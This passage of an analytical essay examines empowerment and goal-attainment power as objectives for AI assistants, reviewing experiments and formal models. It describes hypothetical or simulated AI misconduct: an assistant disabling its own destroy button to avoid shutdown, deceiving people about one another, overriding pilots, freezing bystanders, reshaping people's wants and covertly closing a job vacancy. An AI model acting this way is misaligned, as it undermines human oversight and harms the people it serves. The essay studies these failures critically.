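H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state before anyone knows what she did, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once they know. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the first term favours varied outcomes and the second favours actions with predictable results. The maximum covers every pattern of action she might adopt, so empowerment measures what she could do, regardless of what she actually does.

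*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) compares two agents locked in separate rooms, only one of whom has a key. Suppose, for illustration, that each room has four squares, that only a person's final square counts, and that nothing happens by chance. For the person without a key, her action determines where she ends up, so H(S | A) is zero. H(S) is greatest when all four squares are equally likely, at log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the other person's key opens a door onto twelve more squares, and she has time to reach any of the sixteen, she has log₂ 16, or 4 bits.

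Salge and colleagues show that the same steps work for any number *k* of outcomes that a person can reliably reach. Each outcome has probability 1/*k* and contributes (1/*k*) × log₂ *k* to the uncertainty, so the *k* contributions add up to log₂ *k*. Each extra bit therefore requires twice as many outcomes.

Reliability matters as much as variety. If a machine carries the second person to one of the sixteen squares at random, whatever she does, H(S) is still 4 bits, but knowing her action removes none of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is zero. If she chooses between two doors and the machine sends her through the wrong one 11 per cent of the time, her empowerment is half a bit instead of one. Empowerment also depends on how many steps the calculation covers. If the locked door is five steps away and the calculation covers only three, having the key doesn't increase empowerment.

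In a world without chance, then, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states a person can reach. If each job is a different state, it still ranks the nurse's 40,000 desk jobs above 39,000 different careers, by 15.29 bits to 15.25. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent can score well in a fairly small area that has many states to switch between, much like the nurse's range of desk jobs. But an AI would not increase her empowerment by letting her vote and ignoring the result, because the town would end up the same however she voted. Empowerment therefore measures the effect of a person's choices, but not whether her options are worth having or whether her wants are her own.

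### Mirrors, echoes and an encrypting box

Klyubin and colleagues deliberately counted only influence that an agent can perceive. They were studying how animals and robots might guide themselves, and an animal cannot use an effect it never notices. But the definition creates a loophole when an AI is raising someone else's score. Cannell notes that in a text-based world, a command that echoes what the agent types would come close to the maximum score. A mirror has a similar effect in a three-dimensional world, because every movement produces a different image.

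The scores can be absurd. Unlocking the door would raise the score of the person in the locked room by 2 bits. Giving her a screen that repeats any ten letters she types would raise it by 47 bits, because there are 26¹⁰ possible messages.

Cannell proposes measuring influence on later states of the world instead of on perceptions, and researchers who train assistants generally do this. This closes the loophole only if somebody also decides which states matter, because the world also includes the letters on the screen and the record of the nurse's vote, even if nobody acts on it.

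One commenter on Cannell's essay describes a case that is harder to exclude. An AI forces a person to sit at a box that encrypts her actions and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. Each key leads to a different future, so she has immense control when it is measured in bits. But she has no idea which key leads to which future, so she can't use that control to bring about anything she wants.

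Cannell's essay offers a partial answer, which is to count only the states that a realistic model of the person could reach. He gives the example of fairly short strings of characters that would give anyone who typed them today control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. A naive calculation would count that money as already theirs, although nobody can work out the right string. Counting only reachable states would probably rule out the encrypting box too. But the AI would need to know what each person understands and can work out, which is far more than the assistants researchers have built so far needed to know.

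### Assistants that empower one person

Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed empowerment in 2017 as a replacement for the three laws of robotics. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) summarises their proposal as a combination of the human's empowerment, the robot's own, and the human's influence over the robot. Du and colleagues then tested the idea on real people, which they believe nobody had done successfully before. Their assistant receives its ordinary reward plus a bonus proportional to the person's empowerment, and it never tries to find out what the person wants.

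In the first test, a simulated person stood in the middle of a grid with a heavy block on each side of her and a goal that the assistant could not see. The assistant raised her empowerment by moving blocks out of the way, and she reached her goal in all 100 trials, in 4.8 steps on average. A rival assistant tried to infer her goal. When it had only two candidate goals and one was right, she also reached her goal every time, in only 2.57 steps on average. But when the true goal was missing from its list, she reached it in 55 per cent of trials. Sometimes the assistant put a block on top of the true goal, and she waited beside it until time ran out. The strongest argument for empowerment is that an assistant that doesn't infer what someone wants can't act on a mistaken inference.

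Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags, with a copilot AI that could change their commands. True empowerment would have taken too long to compute, so Du and colleagues instead measured how widely the craft's final positions varied over ten random simulations. When the copilot was also rewarded for keeping this variation high, people landed successfully 33 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent without the added reward. They also rated their control of the craft higher, at 4.7 out of 7 against 3.6, though this difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that the copilot steadied the craft but reduced their control over the side thrusters.

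The bonus worked best in preliminary trials at a weight of only 0.001, and a small weight on this proxy almost doubled people's success. When Du and colleagues made the weight too large, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover. A craft in the air can still go almost anywhere, so landing lowers the score by removing those options. Too much weight could therefore prevent people from landing at all, which is an example of extremal Goodhart in a working system.

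In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained helpers to increase the variety of states that another agent, the leader, would reach within a set number of steps. In a deterministic environment, this is equivalent to an empowerment score calculated from the leader's own habits. The helpers often did well. In a foraging game they were about as useful as helpers trained on the leader's actual reward, and in a game of tag they protected the leader better. In a third test, a helper divided supplies between two consumers with different tastes. The consumers failed to get what they wanted 34 per cent of the time when the helper acted at random, and about 8 per cent when it maximised their choice.

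The result was worse in one small grid, where the leader wanted an apple at the far end of a dead-end corridor and could fetch it without help. Some helpers blocked the entrance because the leader could reach fewer squares from inside the corridor.

In the paper, the blocking occurred when one setting made the helper look only a few steps ahead to estimate the leader's choice, and another made it give a lot of weight to the leader's choice later on. Such a helper did plan for the leader's future, but it judged each future position by only the next few steps from there. When both settings were high, the helper kept out of the way. Cannell attributes the blocking more simply to a short planning horizon.

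A longer look-ahead probably solved the problem because the leader could walk back out of the corridor. The longest look-ahead, twelve steps, covered the whole grid, so entering the corridor put nothing permanently out of reach. But people cannot undo many important choices. Having a child, for example, closes off some futures for good, however far ahead the helper looks. Looking further ahead is also not always safer. When Franzmeyer and colleagues ran Du's method on the same grid, the helper blocked the corridor at every look-ahead from three steps to twelve, but not at one or two. They suspect that Du's simplified measure mixed in the helper's own empowerment.

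In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) wanted to help people reach the states they aim for, rather than every state they could reach. They therefore removed the maximum from the formula. Their measure, effective empowerment, is the influence that a person's actions have on the future when she chooses them as she normally does. A neural network learns to estimate it from experience, so the method can work in more complicated settings. They report that it beat earlier methods on harder versions of Du's grid and worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

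They also prove that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment guarantees people a certain average level of success. The proof assumes that a person tends to choose better actions over worse ones, that she can eventually reach every state, and that the goals she might have cover all states evenly. The guarantee applies to the average over all those goals, so it is of little use to a pilot whose only goal is to land.

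Removing the maximum creates a new problem, because an AI that maximised effective empowerment would have a reason to make people fickle. This follows from the definition, though these experiments did not test for it. A person's actions can carry only as much information as their variety allows. Someone who chooses between two jobs at random each morning can have one bit of effective empowerment. Someone who chooses the same job 99 days out of 100 has at most 0.08 bits, even if she chooses it because she loves it.

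*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. A language model estimates how likely each possible continuation of a person's text is. The method trains the assistant to write the longest continuation whose overall likelihood stays above a threshold, and then to stop. The assistant fills in the routine code and leaves the design decisions to the person.

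This version has less room to go wrong than the hovering copilot, because the assistant learns from a fixed collection of human writing and stops as soon as the person's next move becomes hard to predict. It could still misjudge which decisions matter, since a line of code that a model can easily predict may be one that a particular programmer wanted to write differently.

### What happens to bystanders

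Most of these assistants served one person and ignored everybody else. Yang and colleagues built a set of simulated worlds called Disempower-Grid to test how such an assistant affects a third party. Each world is a five-by-five grid with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant that works only for the user. The user and the bystander each score a point for reaching a goal, then get a new one elsewhere.

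Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts at random, 100 for each of four levels of assistant capability. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's effective empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They calculated how much control the bystander had over the next three steps and summed this over a whole episode. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the total was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

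| What the assistant can do | Empowers the user | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The objective mattered a great deal for the two stronger kinds of assistant, especially when the assistant could freeze the bystander. For the two weaker kinds, the differences between objectives could easily be due to chance.

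Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that infers goals treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user's goal, so it freezes her to remove the noise. An assistant that maximises empowerment calculates the user's possible futures by assuming that the bystander moves at random. This already allows for her movements, so the assistant gains little by stopping them. If this plausible hypothesis is correct, the bystander stays free because of that simplifying assumption, since the assistant's objective gives her no weight. An assistant that predicted her movements accurately might gain more by freezing her.

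In one of the layouts where bystanders lost most, the assistant could push boxes but not pull them. It pushed them towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode while the bystander kept trying to get there. This happened when the assistant maximised empowerment but not when it inferred goals. In another layout, the bystander began shut in a corner by a box. The assistant could have moved the box but did not, because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

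The second case shows how much the results depend on the comparison with a random assistant. A random assistant would probably have moved the box eventually, so leaving it in place counts as disempowerment, even though the bystander was no worse off than with no assistant. The rates in the table therefore include failures to help as well as active harm, and some might be lower against a different baseline.

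Yang and colleagues also prove that a bystander loses empowerment overall if the assistant helps the user at the bystander's expense often enough that these losses outweigh any gains elsewhere. This follows almost directly from adding up the gains and losses. More importantly, trained assistants in the experiments did choose such actions, even when they could have helped the user without harming anyone.

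An obvious fix is for the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In a preliminary test on 110 layouts, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106. Maximising the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. The assistant also needs to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes harder as the number of bystanders grows.

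Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally but acknowledge that there is no correct weighting. An AI that served everyone would also have to choose how to weight people, since each person would be a bystander to all the others. Adding up bits is itself a moral choice, and a strange one, because it makes doubling a prisoner's reachable states from two to four exactly as valuable as doubling a billionaire's from one million to two million.

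### Why Cannell thinks empowerment resists Goodhart's law

Cannell starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals pursue many of the same means. A doctor, a painter and a tyrant all do better if they are healthy, well informed and rich. Cannell argues that the further ahead such agents plan, the more alike their best plans become, and that empowerment measures what these plans have in common. On this view, empowerment, unlike other proxies, comes closer to people's values as the AI plans further ahead.

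If he is right, an AI could empower people and let them decide what to do, without needing a detailed model of anyone's values. It would also have a strong reason to keep them alive, because dead people have no empowerment. It would be less likely to lock in some current idea of the good life that people later outgrow.

In the comments, Cannell states the claim as a limit. Let β be the weight a planner gives to each period relative to the one before. As β approaches 1, the planner becomes indifferent to delay. He says that, for a wide class of values, the plan with the most empowerment then becomes equivalent to the plan that best serves a person's real values.

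Franzmeyer and colleagues cite a theorem by Alexander Turner and others about an agent choosing between two sets of possible futures. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, it is the better choice for most goals. This supports keeping options open on the way to a goal, but it does not show that the goal itself is a state with many options. Salge and colleagues had already warned that an agent maximising empowerment will not seek out a goal state where its empowerment is low.

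### Saving and never spending

Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the essay, objects that an AI that values only people's power would oppose their using it, because using power can reduce it. Suppose a woman's savings and training leave 1,024 different lives open to her, or 10 bits. If she becomes a surgeon in her home town, perhaps 64 remain, or 6 bits. The AI would count this as a serious loss, even though she may have saved and trained for exactly that job.

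An AI that maximises people's control over outcomes would also like them to want power for its own sake, because they would then stop giving it up to get other things. Steiner compares people's values to rivers that all run into one ocean, and writes that "Being in the ocean means forgetting where you started." Whatever people cared about at first, the AI would like them to end up caring about power.

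Another commenter could not see how the formula would distinguish between two cases. An AI might spend Monday collecting resources and give them to a person on Tuesday, which is good. Or it might spend Monday brainwashing her to want more power, so that she collects more resources herself from Tuesday on, which is bad.

Cannell reasonably replies to this version of the worry that an AI more capable than any human could produce wealth far more efficiently by itself than by turning someone into a better earner. He adds that any workable version of the objective must keep track of who the person is over time, which limits how far the AI can change her.

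But his answer covers only the incentive to make people earn more. An AI that already supplies all the wealth would still have a reason to make people spend less of it, and changing their tastes might be the easiest way to do that. Cannell partly concedes this, accepting that the AI might want to make people as patient as itself, and that optimising only for empowerment might eventually remove some human values, though not most of them. Steiner's reply about identity also seems right. A rule that the person must remain recognisably herself would limit how the AI could change her, but it would still look for the most power-seeking version of her that the rule allows.

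Cannell agrees that an AI maximising only empowerment would always put long-term power ahead of short-term enjoyment. But he argues that a lot of apparent spending is really an exchange, since money spent on an evening with friends buys social influence, and a submarine trip buys knowledge and a good story. This is often true, but it is less convincing for another example from the comments, a protester who has herself tied to a tree. Like anyone who commits herself to something, she gives up options deliberately, and being unable to leave is the purpose of her protest.

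JenniferRM, another commenter, raised the most extreme example by asking what the AI would do if someone decided, after five hundred years of full and varied life, to stop living. Cannell replied that an AI devoted only to that person's empowerment would oppose the decision. He later argued that any properly aligned AI would prevent suicide, because the wish to die comes from suffering that nearly everyone would rather have removed. Others disagreed, and one pointed out that euthanasia is legal in several countries. JenniferRM's point also applies to lesser choices, because an AI of this kind would resist any choice that left a person even slightly below her maximum empowerment. If people have to overpower the AI or negotiate with it, its designers have failed. JenniferRM would have the AI suggest ways for people to empower themselves and act only with their permission.

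The commenter who gave the protester example also cited the hovering copilot as evidence that empowerment is not safe to maximise. Cannell answers that Lunar Lander is too short a game to test his claim. He says landing would be the more empowering choice if the craft had limited fuel and the pilot could live for years after landing. He is probably right about that case, but his argument works because he has added a future in which landing opens up more options than it closes. Achieving what people want may not always do that.

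The claim about very patient planners has a deeper problem. Such a person first collects the resources that almost any goal requires, then uses them for what she cares about, such as founding an orchestra or raising six children. If people don't discount the future, almost all the value lies in the long second period, when their plans differ most. Empowerment is a much better guide to the first period than to the second, so letting the discount factor β approach 1 gives more weight to the period where it works poorly. A commenter argues similarly that, for humanity as a whole, the values that differ from empowerment determine what the far future contains.

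Cannell's case for empowerment is therefore strongest when an assistant is helping someone prepare without knowing what she wants, and Du's grid supports it there. As a complete objective for a superintelligence, empowerment looks close to right but flawed, because it would keep people alive, rich and capable while discouraging them from using their lives, wealth or abilities for anything irreversible.

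By the end of the discussion, Cannell defends something less than pure empowerment, which explains the "almost" in his title. He would use empowerment for the long term and learned human values for the short term, so the designer must decide where the short term ends. One commenter warned that an AI behaves like the hovering copilot if it doesn't look far enough ahead, and never lets people spend their money if it looks too far ahead. The learned values could also be slightly wrong, and relying on them would again require the AI to know what people want, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

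## Can a measure built on human goals do better?

Empowerment measures how much a person's actions affect the future, but not whether she could use that influence to get anything she might want. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) try to fix this with a measure that may be called goal-attainment power. It depends on how many possible goals a person could attain and how reliably.

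An AI using this measure would need a model of how the world changes, a list of goals people might have, and a model of how each person would act given each possible goal. It would never guess which goal a person has. Heitzig and Potham avoid such guesses because people's goals change and their behaviour does not fully reveal their goals.

### One person's power

In this model, a goal is a set of world states in which the person has what she wants. Let C be her capability to attain one goal. If the world is already in one of the goal's states, C is 1. Otherwise, C is the average value of C one step later, multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1. To take this average, the AI assumes that she acts as someone with this goal would, and that other people act as they would on average across all the goals they might have. C is therefore her chance of attaining the goal, reduced for delay.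 With a discount factor of 0.99, a goal she is certain to reach in ten steps has a C of about 0.90.

Her power combines these numbers over every goal on the list:

individual power = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1 and sets how much reliability counts. Suppose ζ is 2 and the nurse has four possible goals. One is to stay as she is, which she has already achieved, so its C is 1. Becoming a paramedic and becoming a teacher each have a C of 0.9, and becoming a film star has a C of 0.1. The sum is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81 + 0.01 = 2.63, which gives her 1.4 bits. The film career adds almost nothing because squaring a small chance makes it much smaller.

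Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms. Neutrality requires that power depend only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are. Adding a goal that the person cannot attain must not change her power. If a more likely goal gains probability and a less likely one loses the same amount, her power must increase, which requires ζ to be greater than 1. If delay reduces every capability by the same factor, the ranking of situations must stay the same. Power over two unconnected parts of life must add up, which is why the formula uses a logarithm.

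The axioms do not determine the formula for C, so Heitzig and Potham take the simplest one that satisfies them. They also suggest setting ζ to 2 because this makes the scale symmetrical. Someone who fully controls which of *k* outcomes occurs has log₂ *k* bits, and someone who watches pure chance pick among the same outcomes has minus log₂ *k* bits.

This scale gives a low score to the box that encrypts a person's actions and uses them to decide the fate of the universe. Suppose the box has a million keys, each leading to a different future. By channel capacity, she has about 20 bits of control. But she does not know which key does what, so her chance of reaching any particular future is one in a million. With a ζ of 2, the formula gives her about minus 20 bits, far lower than the score for having no choice.

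### The best size for a menu

Because the formula allows for mistakes, it also penalises menus that are too long. Heitzig and Potham consider a person choosing among *k* options, each of which serves a different goal. She is more likely to pick the option that serves her goal than any other, but she sometimes errs. Her reliability, β, gives the right option a weight of e^β and each wrong option a weight of 1. Her chance of choosing correctly is therefore

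p = e^β / (e^β + *k* − 1)

and her power is log₂(*k* × p^ζ). Adding an option increases *k* but reduces p. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the two effects balance when e^β + *k* − 1 = ζ*k*, so the best menu has

*k* ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

options. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19. The table compares menus of different sizes at these settings.

| Options | Chance of choosing correctly | Goal-attainment power (bits) | Plain count (bits) |
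|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 80% | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| 40,000 | 0.05% | −6.6 | 15.3 |

An AI using this measure would not offer the nurse forty thousand desk jobs unless it could help her choose among them. It would also have a reason to help her, because anything that makes options easier to compare raises β. The measure seems to explain choice overload better than a general rule that long menus are bad, since at β = 10 the best menu has about 22,000 options.

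However, at the menu size that scores highest on the formula, the nurse picks the wrong job 47 per cent of the time. This is because ζ is set to 2, which allows many mistakes in exchange for more attainable goals. If ζ were 10, the best menu would have two options and she would choose correctly about 95 per cent of the time. Choosing ζ therefore means judging how much error is acceptable in people's lives, and a symmetrical scale is a weak reason for picking a particular value.

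The model also treats every wrong option as equally tempting, but in a real shop, an aisle of dog food doesn't make it harder to buy the right bread.

### Several people over time

Simply adding up everyone's bits would give a prisoner no priority over a billionaire, so Heitzig and Potham combine people as follows:

present power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × individual power)

The parameter ξ (xi) is positive and sets how strongly the AI favours people with little power. When ξ is 1, each person adds one divided by her effective number of goals to a total that the AI tries to make small. Raising a prisoner's effective number of goals from two to four then reduces the total half a million times as much as raising a billionaire's from one million to two million.

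The axioms behind this formula require that everyone count equally, that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one be an improvement, and that adding an all-powerful person leave the score unchanged. A corollary is that taking away a person's last choice between two options cannot be worth it if at most 2^ξ − 1 other people, each with one bit, gain power as a result, no matter how much they gain.

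Heitzig and Potham (2025) chose ξ = 1 in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. At that value, this protects her against only one other person. If taking her last choice would let two others go from two options each to five, the total would fall from 1.5 to 1.4, so the AI would do it. Protecting everyone against eight billion others would require a ξ of about 33, but then a person with four options would count for less than a billionth as much as a person with two. Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

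The formula has another consequence that they do not work out, although they expect problems with population ethics. Every person adds a positive amount to the total that the AI tries to keep small, so every birth lowers the AI's score. If the dead drop out of the sum, every death raises the score, and the AI could have a reason to kill people. If a designer instead keeps the dead in the sum with very little power, the AI would have a strong reason to prevent deaths.

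Heitzig and Potham build the long-term score by combining the power humans have at each future moment, with less weight on later moments, and then averaging over possible futures. At both steps, their axioms allow formulas that penalise unevenness, reward it or ignore it. They choose formulas that penalise it, so that the AI prefers steady power to a little now and a lot later, and predictable futures to gambles.

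### What such an AI would do

The only experiment in either paper is a small one by Heitzig and Potham. They placed a simulated person behind a locked door in a grid, with a robot that could fetch the key. The person wanted to reach one square, but the robot treated every open square as a possible goal. It first learned how she would walk towards each square, then which of its own actions raised her power. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of her way.

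It is encouraging that the robot moved aside, since some of the helpers that Franzmeyer and colleagues trained blocked a corridor instead. But opening a door lets a person reach so many new goals that it would raise almost any measure of control. The experiment also had only one simulated person, so it could not test how the robot would trade one person's power against another's. The other predictions come from calculations about very simple situations.

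In one calculation, a person wants the AI to do one of two things, but makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time, both when she gives the order and when she confirms it. If the AI obeys at once, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.89. If it asks her to confirm once, the chance is 0.96. Asking twice lowers the chance very slightly because of the delay. The 2025 paper had predicted that the AI would ask twice, but its formula did not discount the time taken by the first round. An AI that maximised channel capacity would not allow for mistakes, so it would have no reason to ask.

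Heitzig and Potham prove this for an AI that cares only about present power and has bound itself to obey after a fixed number of confirmations. They expect an AI that also cares about later power to ask more often before doing anything irreversible, because waiting preserves her options. Without a binding promise, it might keep finding reasons to wait, much as an AI maximising empowerment would discourage people from spending their savings.

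The AI would have a reason to make such promises. Suppose it can do task A or task B, and it offers a person two unlabelled buttons when only it knows what each one does. She can only guess, so each task has a C of one half and her power is minus 1 bit. She would do better if the AI chose a task itself, which gives her 0 bits. If the AI labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, a person who reads them correctly has 1 bit. This is an improvement over a vote that changes nothing, because the score rises above 0 only if her choice has an effect and she can predict it.

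The predictions about off switches are more troubling. In an example from Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper, a person can attain the equivalent of 100 goals with the AI's help. At each step, the AI expects a 1 per cent chance that she will pause it and a 1 per cent chance that she will destroy it. It leaves the pause button working unless she could attain only about one goal by herself. It disables the destroy button however many goals she could attain by herself, because destruction would end its help for good. If the chance that she destroys it is instead one in a thousand, it leaves both buttons working only if she could attain at least about 92 goals without it.

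An AI could therefore make its own removal look more harmful by making people depend on it. Heitzig and Potham suggest having the AI assume a small chance that it will break down or turn against human power, which should discourage it from making people dependent. This would help, but people most need the destroy button when the AI's measure of freedom is slightly wrong and they have to replace it. An AI that judges its own destruction by that faulty measure will overrate how much it helps them.

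The AI might also deceive people about one another. Heitzig and Potham describe two people who can each cooperate or defect. Each has a one-in-six chance of attaining her goal if both defect, and a three-in-four chance if both cooperate. If only one cooperates, she has a one-in-three chance and the other is certain to succeed. Each therefore does best to cooperate if she expects the other to defect, and to defect if she expects the other to cooperate. With accurate beliefs, one cooperates and the other defects. The AI gets a higher score by convincing each that the other will defect, so that both cooperate.

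Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether this is undesirable, since it raises human power as they measure it. They also propose a penalty for differences between what people believe about each other and what the AI predicts. The penalty seems right if autonomy means governing one's own life, because two people acting on beliefs that another party planted in them are partly carrying out that party's plan, even if both gain from it.

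The AI would also severely restrict dangerous choices. In another example from the 2025 paper, it can give a person a pill that would put her in a permanent coma. If she has about 100 attainable goals while awake and the AI gives the future great weight, it gives her the pill only if the chance that she takes it is below about one in a million at each step. The formula counts entering a coma as only one of her hundred or so possible goals, and reaching it would end all the others. People may welcome that result for a coma pill, but the same reasoning applies, less strongly, to a religious vow or any other commitment that closes off most of a person's alternatives.

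### Trivial goals

Most of the remaining problems are inferred from the formulas. Neutrality between goals prevents the AI from favouring those its designers like, but it also makes trivial goals count as much as vital ones.

Suppose Raz's man in the pit has twenty pebbles and can put each on either of two ledges. If every arrangement is a possible goal and he never makes mistakes, he scores 20 bits, because the bits from independent choices add up. A woman outside the pit with twenty pebbles and a choice of 1,024 careers scores 30 bits. An AI could raise her score to 31 by taking away her choice of career and giving her eleven more pebbles, which are much easier to provide than careers.

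Allowing for human error makes this harder, since nobody can handle thousands of pebbles without slips, but it doesn't make careers count for more. A sensible list of goals would help further, because few people have ever wanted a particular arrangement of pebbles. Heitzig and Potham hope to draw the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general. But they acknowledge that any list can distort the score, because some goals come in many more variations than others, and that somebody could manipulate the list. They therefore consider making every possible state of the world a goal. That removes the designer's discretion, but pebble arrangements then count again, since moving one pebble changes the state of the world.

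### Changed wants

In the opening scene, the AI nudged the nurse's tastes towards the jobs it could most easily supply. Goal-attainment power doesn't reward this. Its list of possible goals includes becoming a paramedic whether or not she wants to, so persuading her to prefer a desk job leaves the sum unchanged. This is an advantage over measures that use people's actual preferences, because an AI can score well on those by changing the preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

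But the score doesn't fall either. Suppose a programme of gentle persuasion makes everyone slightly better at planning and, as a side effect, leaves nearly everyone wanting the same quiet life. The nurse could still become a paramedic, and would probably succeed if she tried, but she would never want to. The AI would count the better planning but not this loss, because its measure ignores which goals people have.

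Sometimes the AI would even gain by changing the nurse herself. C depends on how she would act if she had a given goal, and Heitzig and Potham allow the model of her behaviour to include habits that persist whatever her goal is. Suppose she would not move far from her elderly mother, and the AI's model treats this as such a habit. The habit then lowers her calculated chance of attaining every goal that requires moving, so weakening her attachment to her mother would raise her score. The same would be true of a refusal to lie or a dislike of hurting competitors, since much of what the formula treats as imperfect pursuit of goals is part of a person's character.

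Giving some goals more weight than others could solve the problem of trivial goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle course in which the AI gradually learns what people actually want and gives those goals more weight. Pebbles would then count for little, but the nurse's score would rise whenever she came to want something easier to attain, so the AI would again be rewarded for reshaping her wants. Weights that the designer fixes in advance avoid this, but then somebody has to decide which goals matter, and the AI could neglect any goal that gets too little weight.

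### Convenient models of people

All these scores come from the AI's own model of how people behave. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in training, level of detail or the list of goals could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models and lead to "wishful thinking". They are especially concerned about the model of human behaviour, and they call for independent researchers to test the whole approach adversarially.

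Suppose the nurse's true reliability is 3, but the AI believes it is 5. Under the menu formula, the AI would offer her 147 options instead of 19 and calculate that she had 5.2 bits of power. She would actually have 1.1 bits, less than half of what the 19-option menu would give her.

Observing her would correct some errors of this kind, since the AI could notice that she often regrets her choices. It would help much less with goals she never pursues. The score depends on how well she would do at hundreds of possible lives, but she will try only a few. An AI could therefore believe for a long time, without seeing any contrary evidence, that people were free to live in ways that nobody attempts.

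### Soft maximisation

Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some subtle parts of power, and fear that an AI maximising it fully would drive these parts to very bad levels, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. They therefore use soft maximisation, in which the AI favours higher-scoring actions without always taking the best one. One setting determines how strongly the AI favours high scores. In the grid experiment it is 5, which makes an action 32 times as likely as one that scores one bit lower. Heitzig and Potham also mention using the measure as a constraint on an AI with some other objective.

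*Embedded Agency* gives a simple argument for limiting how hard an AI optimizes. If a large heap of apples contains one rotten apple, picking at random is very likely safe. An AI that searches for the apple with the highest score may find the rotten one, if whatever makes it rotten also makes it score well.

Soft maximisation lies between picking at random and always picking the action with the highest score, so its safety depends on the size of the errors. Suppose an AI has a thousand harmless actions with equal scores and one harmful action that it mistakenly scores four bits higher. At a setting of 5, it takes the harmful action 99.9 per cent of the time. At a setting of 1, it does so only 1.6 per cent of the time, but it would take an action that really was four bits better just as rarely. Lowering the setting reduces the AI's harmful mistakes and its useful help in the same proportion,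 because the AI can't tell an overrated action from a good one.

Language models are commonly trained with a safeguard, a penalty for moving away from a trusted starting behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) also finds that this penalty does not reliably prevent harm when huge errors in the reward are too common, although a reward with an upper limit prevents the worst failure. Goal-attainment power has such a limit, since no C exceeds 1 and nobody can have more bits than the logarithm of the number of goals. But when the list of goals is long, the limit is far too high to rule out an error of four bits.

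Soft maximisation also has a danger, because an AI that sometimes takes low-scoring actions may take a disastrous one. In an example from Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper, an AI opens boxes of switches and hands a person the ones she can read. It keeps the rest, which are more numerous, and so unintentionally gains more power than she does. If some of the switches could destroy the world, the AI has a small chance of flipping one by mistake. Heitzig and Potham suggest that it should plan as though it will be careless later, so that it stops opening boxes sooner, and then choose its actual actions more strictly by score. That would reduce its slips but also make it more likely to take any action that its measure overrates.

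## How can people keep their formal choices and lose the substance?

Under goal-attainment power, an AI gets no credit for a vote it ignores, like the nurse's in the opening scene. But a choice can lose most of its substance and still have some effect, which is much harder to detect than an ignored vote.

### The overseer who rarely acts

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) imagines a man, Black, who wants Jones to do a certain thing. Black would rather not reveal himself, so he waits until Jones is about to decide and intervenes only if Jones is going to decide against it. He would then use a threat, a potion or direct manipulation of Jones's brain to make Jones do it. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never has to act.

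Frankfurt used the case to attack the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet it would be unreasonable to excuse him, since Black played no part in what Jones did. The philosopher Richard Holton stresses in his teaching notes that this argument concerns responsibility, not freedom. Frankfurt writes of Jones, "What action he performs is not up to him."

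An AI could treat the nurse the same way. Suppose its goal is for her to stay in nursing. It leaves her alone while she applies only for nursing posts, but if she ever started an application to the ambulance service, it would make sure the vacancy closed that morning. She never starts one, so in forty years the AI never interferes with her. Black needs some way to predict Jones's decision, and Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch before one decision and never before the other. An AI that knew the nurse well would have far better evidence for predicting her decisions.

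Philosophers still disagree about whether such cases work. In *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, Uzquiano describes the "flicker" objection that Jones keeps a small alternative because he can still give the sign that would make Black intervene. The usual reply is that an involuntary sign is too slight to matter for responsibility. An AI that measures control poorly could give the flicker more weight. Whether the vacancy closes depends on the nurse, so an AI that counted every effect she has on the world would treat causing her own obstruction as a form of influence.

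Alvarez argues in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the ‘Principle of Alternate Possibilities’* that the cases are inconsistent, because nothing can cause a person to perform an action that the person cannot avoid. If she is right, Black can't make Jones act. But an AI only needs to control what happens, and it can do so by closing the vacancy, without making the nurse act.

### Results that the AI corrects

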